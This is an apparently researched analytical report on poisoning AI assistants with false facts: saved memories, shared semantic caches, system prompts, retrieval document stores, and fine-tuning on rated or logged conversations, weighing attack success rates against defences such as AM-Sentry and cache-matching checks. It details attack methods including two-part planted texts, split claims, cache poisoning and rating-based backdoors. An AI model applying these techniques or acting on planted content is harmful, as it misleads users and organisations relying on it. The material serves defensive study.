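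Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records, but that is a long way to extrapolate from six. The total matters less than how many genuine records resemble the question, and a memory with millions of records may have none about a particular patient. Similarly, an assistant that has often given the correct hotel cap of 180, and saved those answers, has some protection, but a new employee's assistant may have no note about hotels except the false one, which is close to the empty-memory condition. The assistant could still retrieve the genuine policy from the document store, but none of these studies tests what happens when it retrieves both a false note and a correct document.

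### Trust scores and AM-Sentry

Sunil and colleagues tried to protect the memory by giving each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combined a model's assessment with checks for dangerous code and known attack phrases. When GPT-4o-mini made the assessment, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which left the memory free of poisoned records but useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted record scored 1.0, so checking the scores again at retrieval would not have removed any of them.

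Torres and colleagues propose a more structured defence, AM-Sentry, with a filter before saving and another after retrieval. The saving filter has three levels. At the lowest, a model simply decides whether the note is likely to be useful. At the middle level, a model scores the note's origin, trustworthiness, type and utility, and the software calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

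vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The assistant saves the note if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1.0 for type and a fact scores 0, so the vulnerability of a plain fact is always zero, whoever sent it. Suppose an unknown outsider emails the false hotel cap, and the model gives it the lowest possible trust, 0, but rates it as essential information, with a utility of 1.0. Its usefulness is then 0.6, so the assistant saves it. The formula blocks instructions from strangers but can let false facts through. In the tests, this level still admitted about 70% or more of the polite attack messages with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

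The strictest level uses seven scores and rejects outright any note that the model thinks could do harm by changing the assistant's behaviour. This check matters for a hotel cap because an unverifiable figure from an untrusted outsider could still get a combined score of 0.6, above the 0.4 needed to pass, if it contradicts no other note and contains no instruction or sensitive data. A second model then looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first.

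At the strictest level, the share of poisoned messages saved fell to an average of 15% for GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini. It was 77% for Llama, which struggled with the checklist. After Torres and colleagues added the retrieval filter, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three stronger models, and 20% on Llama. The assistants lost little accuracy on a simulated week of office tasks.

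These are large improvements on 60%, but the attackers didn't know about the defence and didn't try to get around it. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Their averages cover leaked information, redirected mail and false information, and a model is more likely to detect the harm in a redirected email than in a hotel cap.

An attacker could also split the claim across notes. One note might place Lyon in the top band of cities, and another, weeks later, might give the top band's limit as 480 euros. Neither looks wrong on its own. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) included such cases in a benchmark of 1,227 attacks on ten models. Filters that check each note before saving it stopped many single false notes but were much less reliable against split claims and notes that have no effect until a particular task comes up. With no defence, poisoned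 memory produced the attacker's intended response 55% to 67% of the time, with GPT-5 at the upper end.

### Attempts in the wild

These experiments don't measure how often people poison assistants' memories outside research. The best evidence of attempts comes from Microsoft, whose researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days. They found 50 distinct memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The links, often behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI", opened an assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

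All 31, including a security vendor, were real businesses promoting themselves. They didn't need much skill, since anyone can download a free software package that adds such buttons to a website. Its promoters describe the technique as search-engine optimisation for language models.

The count is evidence that businesses are trying to write to the memory of other people's assistants, but it doesn't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the claim or how many later recommendations changed. The fifty prompts are all different, so a prompt emailed to a million people counts once. The researchers looked only at email traffic, although many of these buttons are on web pages. Microsoft says that the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occur.

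David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers aren't using memory poisoning broadly yet and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals, because Microsoft found marketers using it. Kasabji gives no count, though, and he acknowledges that such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for security staff to find, so a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that few have happened.

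Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking, review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. Security teams can search emails, chat messages and click records for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should find the promotional links, but it would miss an email that states a false hotel cap as a simple fact. An employee reviewing saved memories could also easily mistake "hotel cap: 480 euros" for something they had told the assistant.

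Kasabji recommends storing each memory with its source and date. An employee who sees that the figure came from an outside email would then have a reason to check the travel policy before booking.

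## False answers in shared caches, system prompts and document stores

A false hotel cap in a shared cache, a system prompt or a document store can reach everyone who uses the assistant, unlike a note in one employee's saved memories. An attacker may be able to plant it in a cache just by asking an ordinary question, whereas changing a system prompt normally takes administrator rights or a break-in.

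### How a cache matches questions

Alongside each past question and answer, a semantic cache stores the question's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new question arrives, the software compares its embedding, q, with each stored one, k, by calculating their cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the best match reaches a set threshold, the software returns the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers, and the software stores the new pair.

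Suppose a company allows 180 euros a night in Lyon but 260 in Zurich, and the cache holds a correct answer about Zurich. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but these invented ones contain two:

| Question | Embedding | Similarity to the stored question |
|---|---|---|
| What is the hotel cap in Zurich? (stored) | (4, 3) | 1.00 |
| What is the hotel cap in Lyon? | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| How much may I pay for a room in Zurich? | (5, 0) | 0.80 |

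The similarity for Lyon is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. With a threshold of 0.8, the software answers "260 euros" to both new questions, which is wrong for Lyon. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the results worse, because the software still accepts the wrong match for Lyon but now rejects the correct match for the other question.

Wrong matches are common even without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed three sets of real prompts through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. Only 15.8% of the matches among chatbot prompts were valid, meaning both prompts called for the same answer. The figure was 14.2% for search queries and 53.3% for classification tasks. They used one embedding model for this test, and 0.90 may be a stricter threshold with another.

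The problem is hard to avoid, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, explain by comparing caches with cryptographic hash functions. A good hash function turns nearly identical inputs into very different outputs, which makes it hard to find two inputs that match. A semantic cache saves money only if similar inputs do match. If a stored answer is correct for a share c of incoming questions and the cache returns it for a share h, then

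share of wrong answers ≥ 1 − c/h

An answer that is correct for 3% of questions but returned for 4% is therefore wrong at least a quarter of the time.

### Poisoning a cache with an ordinary question

An attacker only has to be a user of a shared cache to poison it. They send a question that other people are likely to ask, along with text that leads the model to answer it falsely. The software stores the answer and gives it to the next person who asks, without running the model again. At a company, the attacker could be an employee, or a customer if customers and staff share a cache.

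Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this on Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba Cloud in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. They set up their own assistant on each service, so no outside users received the false answers. The thresholds were 0.75 on AWS and 0.8 on the other two. In each run, they filled the cache with 1,000 questions from public collections and tried to poison the answer to another question, without using any knowledge of the embedding model or threshold.

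The tests used three kinds of added text: a direct request for the false content, invented background information supporting it, and an injected command to ignore the question. The table shows how often the target question then received the false answer.

| Added text | AWS | Azure | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Invented background | 76% | 90% | 77% |
| Injected command | 87% | 91% | 93% |

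Invented background is the closest of these to a plain false fact, and it worked at least three-quarters of the time on every service. The paper gives an overall rate of 82% for AWS, but the three figures average about 81%.

A poisoned cache can return the false answer to other users even when they reword the target question. Wu and colleagues poisoned the answers to 20 questions in GPTCache, an open-source cache, and had a model rephrase each question 20 times. On average, 95.7% of the rephrasings returned the false answer.

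Raising the threshold made little difference until it passed 0.95, when the attack's success fell sharply. But a threshold that high also makes the cache miss many genuine rephrasings. Correct answers already in the cache gave some protection, because a stored question very similar to the target could outrank the attacker's. Having more questions in the cache did not help by itself.

An attacker can wait for the correct entry to expire. Alibaba deletes entries after ten seconds by default, and the researchers used the same setting on AWS and Azure, which have no default. At that setting, keeping a false answer in place would take about 8,600 requests a day. These would cost an estimated 90 US cents, but anyone reading the logs would notice them.

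A ten-second expiry time would also make the attack almost useless at a company where three people a day ask about hotels, but the cache would then save the company hardly any money. The company would more likely keep answers for hours or days, and a false answer would last just as long.

Alibaba confirmed the risk and agreed to add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure told the researchers that they were still investigating.

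The attacker's prompt can be about a different subject from the victim's question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues automatically searched for strings of text that, when added to an unrelated prompt, made its embedding match that of the victim's question. The cache returned the attacker's answer 86% of the time. But these strings are easier to detect than fluent text. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested eight defences against this attack, seven blocked more than 95% of the poisoned entries.

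### Cache defences and plain false facts

Wu and colleagues first tested three existing kinds of filter on the attacker's prompts. One looks for unnatural text, one rewrites each prompt before using it, and one uses classifiers trained to detect injected instructions. Their average F1 scores were 0.37, 0.53 and 0.50. An F1 score is close to 1 only if a filter catches most attacks and raises few false alarms.

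The averages don't show how much better the classifiers were at catching commands than false facts. When the attackers didn't know how the cache worked, the classifiers caught 95% of the injected commands but none of the prompts with invented background.

The researchers' own defence looks at the stored answer instead. It measures how unlikely that answer is, according to a language model, as a reply to the new question, and had an F1 score of 0.87. But many of the test questions were about public facts, such as the world's highest mountain, where a wrong name stands out. A hotel cap of 480 euros probably would not stand out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness with open-ended questions, such as requests for product recommendations.

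*LaCache* (2026) describes a defence in which the model starts to answer the new question and the software compares the opening words with the stored answer. In the paper's own tests, the defence cut successful attacks to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the cache's usefulness. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that the LaCache defence blocked only 36.8% of the entries poisoned in the way Wu and colleagues describe. They say this is because a wrong answer can use much the same words as the right one. For example, "The hotel cap is 480 euros" differs from the correct answer by one digit.

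Their rival method uses the fact that a poisoned question contains text that an honest user would not write. The software deletes parts of the stored question, k, to produce shorter versions, s, and calculates

gain = highest similarity(s, q) − similarity(k, q)

If the full stored question has a similarity of 0.88 to the new one and a shortened version has 0.99, the gain of 0.11 suggests that the deleted part didn't belong there. Deleting a harmless phrase like "please answer briefly" also produces a gain, so a second check tests whether the deleted text seems to have influenced the stored answer. The software rejects the match only if both checks find a problem.

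The checks blocked 95.6% of the entries poisoned by the method of Wu and colleagues, at a setting meant to reject about 5% of good matches. The share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell from 80.2% to 2.6%. When the false content was shorter and blended into the question, the checks blocked 82.0% of entries. They add about a tenth of a millisecond or less to each match, while asking another model to judge the match takes 4.4 seconds.

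The method depends on the model answering the plain question correctly and on the stored question containing everything the attacker wrote. These assumptions may not hold for a hotel cap. An attacker could state the false cap in one message and ask the plain question in the next. If the cache stores only the latest message, there is nothing suspicious to delete. There is also nothing suspicious to delete if an honest employee asks the question and the model takes 480 from a false wiki page.

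### Who can change a system prompt

In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) tested several ways of corrupting a system prompt. They added direct orders, such as to treat all code as free of vulnerabilities, as well as examples with wrong answers and examples that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. In one example of faulty reasoning, 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. A model that copies this method will decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8.

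The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks such as detecting spam and comparing numbers. Direct orders worked on every task with every model. False examples had more effect in continuing conversations, where the attacker could reinforce them in the opening messages. Faulty reasoning worked best on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step did not protect it, but spelling out the correct steps protected it when comparing numbers.

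Guo and Cai graded the attacks only as highly, partly or not effective, so nobody can compare their results with the success rates in other studies. They also didn't test factual questions. But a false cap in the system prompt would very likely work, because one false sentence in an ordinary message misled most of the commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested.

Their definition of poisoning is too broad to be much use to a company. If s is the original system prompt and s′ the changed one, the change counts as poisoning when some set of user messages, x, gets different answers:

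f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x)

An administrator who updates an outdated hotel cap meets this definition. A company needs to know who changed the prompt and whether they had permission.

Guo and Cai assume that the attacker can already edit the system prompt. They suggest the attacker might exploit a flaw in the application or one of its software libraries, intercept its traffic with the model, or distribute an application that already contains a poisoned prompt. An attacker can't do any of these by chatting with the assistant. They also count the opening instruction of a conversation as an "implicit" system prompt. Any user can write one, but it affects only that conversation. The main exception is software that copies users' text into the real system prompt, as Claude Code once did with saved memories.

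A case from 2026 shows how a break-in could expose system prompts. The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, an internal assistant, for its more than 43,000 employees. The security company CodeWall claims in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its automated attack program gained full read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours. The Decoder reports in *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* that the program used SQL injection, a decades-old technique that slips commands into a database query. The program attacked the database directly and did not need to manipulate the model.

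The same database held Lilli's system prompts. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists 95 writable prompts and 3.68 million pieces of documents prepared for retrieval. An intruder with that access could have planted a false hotel cap in the prompts or the documents. The Decoder says an attacker could have silently changed the prompts, but does not report that this happened.

McKinsey confirmed the flaw. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed the problem within hours and found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention the system prompts. Even if CodeWall's account is entirely right, one case doesn't show how often outsiders can write to system prompts. A dishonest or careless administrator is a more direct risk, because they already have access.

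### Five false texts among millions

More people write to document stores than to system prompts, and employees often add pages as part of their job. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how few false texts an attacker would need to add. The search component must retrieve a planted text for the target question, and the text must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

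The researchers built each planted text from two parts, one resembling the question and the other supporting the false answer in about 30 words. For example, the first part could repeat "What is the hotel cap?" and the second could announce a limit of 480 euros. The first part makes the text easy to find, since the announcement alone might rank too low in the search. In the setting reported here, the researchers had no access to the stored documents, the search component or the model.

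The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public collections, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million genuine texts, and planted five texts per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time, and GPT-4 gave it 97%, 93% and 92% of the time. These figures come from automatic text matching. When people checked GPT-4's answers for the smallest collection, they found the false answer in 92% of them instead of 97%.

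Tests with other kinds of planted text show why both conditions matter. The table gives the share of planted texts that the search retrieved, followed by the share of questions to which PaLM 2 gave the false answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) | HotpotQA (5.2 million) | MS-MARCO (8.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
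| A false passage alone | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% / 62% | 99% / 93% | 75% / 71% |
| The question and a false passage | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

The row for a false passage alone is the most worrying for a company. These passages included nothing designed to attract the search component, like a wiki page that gets the cap wrong, and they still succeeded for 57% to 100% of the questions.

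The main results are less impressive than the size of the collections suggests, because the search retrieved five texts for each question and the attacker had planted five. In the smallest collection, 96% of the texts given to the model were therefore false, and the millions of genuine texts had almost no influence.

### Tests closer to a real document store

*ToxicRAG* (2026) reduces the number of planted documents to one per question. The document presents the false answer as an update by acknowledging the old answer, giving a made-up reason for the change and attributing the new answer to an authority. This attack had the highest reported success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, although some gains were small and one result was a tie. The planted document could influence an answer without being the top search result.

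A false hotel cap suits this approach well because a page can say that finance raised the limit from 180 to 480 euros in March, which explains why older documents give the lower figure. Real policy updates look the same, so rejecting every document that contradicts an older one would also block honest corrections.

The tests still differed considerably from conditions in a company, because they used samples of the document collections, a simple prompt and models with only four to eight billion weights. *Confundo* (2026) also points out that many earlier attacks used very short documents, whereas a real system usually cuts long documents into chunks before indexing them. Chunking can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that states the false answer. This would be less of an obstacle to planting a false hotel cap, because one short sentence can both match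 the search and state the cap.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) uses planted paragraphs that repeat key terms from the question in a neutral, encyclopedic tone. It measures retrieval separately from the model's final response, which helps in choosing a remedy. Adjusting the search may help if it ranks a false page too high, but the search is not the problem if the model repeats the false page's answer despite also receiving a correct page.

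### How a user's words become documents

In these experiments, the researchers put their texts directly into the store. Zou and colleagues suggest that real attackers could edit Wikipedia, publish web pages for a system to collect, or, as insiders, add files to a private store. They cite an earlier estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Outsiders usually can't edit a company's wiki, but they may be able to write something that the company later indexes.

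For example, an employee writes in a support ticket to the travel desk, "I was told the hotel cap is now 480 euros. Can you approve a room at 450?" The figure is false, but the travel desk approves the room for another reason and closes the ticket. The approval makes the figure look official. If the company indexes closed tickets so that its assistant can reuse past solutions, the next person who asks about hotels may get an answer based on this one. The ticket puts a false figure beside a question in an employee's own words, much like the texts that Zou and colleagues built on purpose.

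Chat transcripts can have the same effect if software saves them in a folder that the search covers. The false figure might be a user's claim or the assistant's own mistake. Once the indexing software cuts the transcript into chunks, the chunk containing "the cap is 480 euros" may no longer show who said it or that someone later corrected it.

An assistant's error can become a source when an employee copies it into a wiki. For example, an employee asks about hotels, gets the false answer 480 and adds it to the team's travel page. The assistant later retrieves the page and cites it to a colleague. The colleague sees that a real employee wrote the page and has no reason to suspect that the figure came from the assistant.

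An ordinary message can therefore reach a document store, but only if a person or program copies it to an indexed location that other people are allowed to read. The experiments above don't measure how often that happens. Their success rates apply only once the false text is in the store.

Correcting the page may not remove the false figure. Wu and colleagues note that semantic caches can hold retrieved documents as well as finished answers. If the cache stored either one before the correction, the assistant can keep answering 480.

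## How prompts and ratings can reach the weights

A prompt can change a model's parametric knowledge only if someone saves the conversation, or a rating of it, and later trains the model on it. Once the model has been trained on a false cap on hotel spending, deleting that cap from the assistant's documents, memory and cache is not enough to restore the right answer, because the false figure can come back in a new conversation whose context contains nothing about hotels.

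### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Researchers have done this deliberately with a method called context distillation. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, wanted a model to keep the benefit of a long prompt without having to reread it for every question. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the prompt in its context. A second copy, the student, starts with the same weights but doesn't see the full prompt. Training adjusts the student's weights until its answers match the teacher's:

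p(answer | question, new weights) ≈ p(answer | prompt and question, old weights)

In an appendix, they used the method to plant false facts from CounterFact, a common test set in editing research. For each of 34 facts, they gave the teacher a prompt with the false version, worked examples and an instruction to leave unrelated facts alone. The model was an 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5. The scores are the share of cases in which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the competing one.

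| | Rephrased questions about the false fact | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 34% | 80% |
| Teacher, with the prompt | 73% | 58% |
| Student after training | 79% | 48% |

The student adopted the false fact at least as well as the teacher, even without the prompt, but it also got more of the neighbouring facts wrong. Snell and colleagues attributed these errors to the weak teacher and expected larger models to do better. GPT-3 scored 75% on neighbouring facts with the same prompt, but they couldn't distil it to test this.

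### Rating a false statement up

Snell and colleagues controlled both the prompt and the training. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Andreas and colleagues asked whether an ordinary user could plant a fact using only messages and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Developers already use such ratings for preference tuning, which makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The paper cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that training on user feedback had made a model unacceptably sycophantic, or too eager to please.

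The attacker in this study can't write the model's replies, so they send a prompt that leads the model to pick at random between a false statement and a harmless one. They upvote the false statement when it appears or downvote the harmless one. The developer later trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's.

For most of the experiments, the researchers used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual rated replies. For each reply, it calculates

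r = log [p(reply | prompt, new weights) / p(reply | prompt, old weights)]

which is positive if training has made the reply more likely. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

loss = 1 − σ(f β (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. z measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have drifted overall, and β sets the balance between following the ratings and staying close to the old model. Making an upvoted reply more likely therefore lowers the loss, as does making a downvoted reply less likely.

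The attack works best when the model gives the false statement about half the time. If it already gives the statement 99% of the time, an upvote can hardly make it more likely. If it gives it only 1% of the time, an upvote would have a large effect, but the attacker would rarely see the statement to upvote it. With just two possible replies, the average push from the attacker's upvotes at the start of training is proportional to

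p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the false statement. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 25 times its value when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

Real models came reasonably close to an even split. A Qwen model with seven billion weights gave the false statement 46.67% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, the open model used in the main experiments, included it in 68% of replies.

### Results when the model had two options

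Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated replies. The attacker supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from a public collection that stood in for honest users' feedback. The false claim was about an invented animal, the "wag", said to live in African jungles. The researchers then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to a false statement or an accurate one.

The model preferred the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question that later users would ask. It was 97% when the researchers let the attacker write the training replies directly, so having to rely on the model's own replies weakened the attack considerably. Random choice would give 50%, so a score of 51% means the model had stopped rejecting the claim but had not firmly learned it.

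The attack worked better with false financial news. The researchers used four made-up reports, including a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index, and the model's preference for the false statements rose from 34% to 80.7%. They attribute the high starting figure to small models' tendency to make things up. Some of the increase may have come from the model learning to prefer headlines to general descriptions, whether or not it learned the false claims. In one training example, the alternative to a false report of an interest-rate rise was a general description of how the US central bank works.

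Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed around 60% in the animal experiments and rose by about two points in the news experiment. A developer who ran only this kind of benchmark after an update would have missed the attack, because noticing it required asking about the affected facts.

Adding ordinary ratings weakened the attack only a little. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, the model preferred the false news 85% of the time with 2,000 ordinary ratings and 73% with 10,000. One version of the paper reports the 73% result for 1,000 poisoned ratings, or one for every ten ordinary ones, but another reports it for a ratio of one to 100. The first is safer to rely on because it also gives the starting figure for that comparison, 32%.

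The ordinary ratings were unlikely to counteract the attack, because they were about unrelated subjects and Zephyr had already been trained on the collection they came from. A company's log would presumably include upvotes from some employees for the correct hotel cap of 180 euros. The study doesn't test how well the attack works against ratings that contradict it.

### Results when the model wrote its own answer

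An employee who asks about the hotel cap doesn't usually offer the assistant two figures to choose from. Hilel and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as what a wag is, and the attack mostly failed. They trained the model on 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, 10% to 40% of them poisoned. In every combination, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge, for both the invented animals and the financial news.

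With KTO, the false claims appeared only when the researchers used far more poisoned data. In experiments they call preliminary, they trained on 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, and 16% of the answers repeated the false content. Few attackers could supply half of a developer's feedback. GPT-4o judged the answers and gave some credit for indirect influence, so the 16% may include answers that repeated the claim only in part.

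A model can prefer a false statement in a two-way test and still almost never generate it. Suppose training raises the probability of the answer "480 euros" to 2%, while "180 euros" has 1% and "I don't have your company's travel policy" has most of the rest. The model will pick 480 over 180 whenever those are the only two options, but an employee who asks for the cap will nearly always be told that the model doesn't have the policy.

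Insecure code was the exception. When 200 of the 2,000 ratings were poisoned, 60% of the model's open-ended answers contained the same security flaw, a setting that switches off a check on a website's identity. The model could already write this setting. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it already does than to teach it a new concept that contradicts its existing knowledge.

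A false hotel cap doesn't fit neatly into either group. The model has learned no figure that contradicts 480, but it also hasn't learned to associate 480 with this company's policy. The results for wags and for code don't show which group the false cap would resemble.

The attack was also much weaker with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. Hilel and colleagues report that the false claim appeared in 11% of two-option tests and 5% of open-ended answers. It isn't clear whether the 11% is the total or the increase over the original model. They call the effects "comparable to KTO", which is hard to reconcile with their KTO results of 51% and 65% on the same data.

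*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found the same gap between preferring a reply and producing it. The study used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make models express hostility to AI when a certain kind of topic came up. The models learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. The paper suggests this is because DPO rewards the difference in likelihood between the two replies and does not directly maximise the likelihood of the preferred one.

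### Whether the model's knowledge changes for good

Hilel and colleagues claim that ordinary users can make lasting changes to a model, including implanting knowledge. The effect is persistent in one respect, in that it appears in new conversations without the attacker's prompt, unlike the effect of false examples in the context.

The evidence that ratings can teach a model false facts is much weaker. A model that picks the wag statement from a pair but never volunteers it hasn't learned that wags exist. The false content appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers after KTO training with 5,000 poisoned examples, and in 5% after DPO training with 200 poisoned pairs. The study also doesn't show that the changes survive another round of training, as they would have to in a regularly updated product.

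Better evidence that false facts can last comes from attacks on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Some of the poisoned text was conversations containing false comparisons, such as a claim that California is larger than Texas. The researchers then turned the models into assistants through two more stages of ordinary training, and could still measure the false preferences afterward.

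They too measured success mainly by comparing the probabilities of two answers, but they also show a model with seven billion weights writing that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The attack needed about 100 million tokens of false text. An attacker might be able to publish that much on the web, but could not supply it through thumbs-up ratings.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

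For at least one kind of attack, a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough even in a very large training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

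The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a company might do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely affected it. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, so a company can be exposed even if it doesn't run its own model.

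These numbers probably don't transfer directly to false facts. A trigger phrase is rare by design, so even 100,000 clean examples may contain nothing that contradicts what the model learned about it. A log of employees' questions about hotels would contain correct answers to the question the attacker targets, and those would compete with the false ones. Souly and colleagues also let the attacker write the poisoned examples in full, which someone who can only rate replies can't do.

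Further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German. The backdoor weakened faster or slower depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant.

### Whether providers train on business conversations

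When a company rents its model, whether prompts and ratings can reach the weights depends first on the provider's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude ordinary conversations in their paid business products from training by default, with a partial exception for ratings.

As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* applies to commercial products such as Claude for Work. If an employee clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch ratings off.

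OpenAI doesn't use business customers' data to improve its models unless they opt in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains how an organisation's owner can do so. Some organisations receive free daily usage in return for sharing their traffic, which gives a small company a reason to opt in. Customers on the Enterprise plan can't share inputs and outputs this way.

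Google promises not to use prompts or responses from paid use of the Gemini API, its interface for developers, to improve its products. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed it to use prompts and responses from the unpaid service, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where the paid terms applied to everyone. Those terms and Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service* both treat feedback separately from customers' content, so the promise about prompts and responses doesn't clearly cover feedback.

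| Product | Training on conversations by default | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Work, Anthropic API | No | May send the whole conversation to training; owners can switch ratings off |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, OpenAI API | No | For the API, off until an owner opts in |
| Gemini API, paid use | No | Covered by separate data terms |
| Personal ChatGPT account | Yes, unless the user opts out | May send the whole conversation to training even after opting out |

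The business terms don't cover employees who use personal accounts for work. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic can train on new and resumed chats from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans unless the user turns the setting off. An employee who pastes a false policy into a personal account may therefore supply it as training data, even if the company's contract forbids training.

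Two of Anthropic's privacy measures could make poisoned ratings harder to recognise. Anthropic separates feedback from user and customer identities before using it, which may hide that 200 similar ratings came from one person, unless an earlier check caught them. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. If a false policy document in Drive caused the assistant to answer 480, the stored conversation may contain the wrong answer but not the document that caused it.

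These terms set out what providers may do with ratings, but not how much weight a rating gets or how providers filter out bad ones. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not assess. One company's hotel cap is an unlikely target in a model that serves millions of people, because the false figure would matter only when someone asked about that company. An attacker would gain more from the same effort by planting a false claim about a well-known product.

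### Companies that train on their own logs

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own assistant's logs can't rely on a provider's terms, because the company itself decides what goes into training. Its situation is also closer to the experiments, since it may be training a small open model on only a few thousand ratings. One determined employee could submit 200 ratings. If the assistant also serves customers, outsiders can submit ratings too.

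The company can also poison its own model without an attacker taking part in the training. Suppose the assistant has been answering 480 because of a false wiki page. The company saves the questions and answers as training examples but leaves out the retrieved pages to keep the examples short. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer 480 even without the page in its context. This is context distillation of a false document, and correcting the wiki afterwards won't undo the training.

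A semantic cache could multiply the mistake. If it returns the same wrong answer to forty employees, the log may hold forty copies of it, each paired with a slightly different wording of the question. Such variety usually helps a model learn a fact, so here it would help the model learn the wrong cap.

Keeping only the answers that users liked might not remove these examples. Employees planning a trip have good reason to like an answer that gives a limit of 480. If finance rejects their claim weeks later, they are unlikely to go back to the conversation and click thumbs down.

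None of the studies above trains a model on a real company's logs, so we don't know how many wrong answers it would take to change the hotel cap the model gives. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce saved answers, is probably riskier than preference tuning because it directly raises the probability of writing "480 euros". The ratings attack often changed only which of two statements the model preferred.

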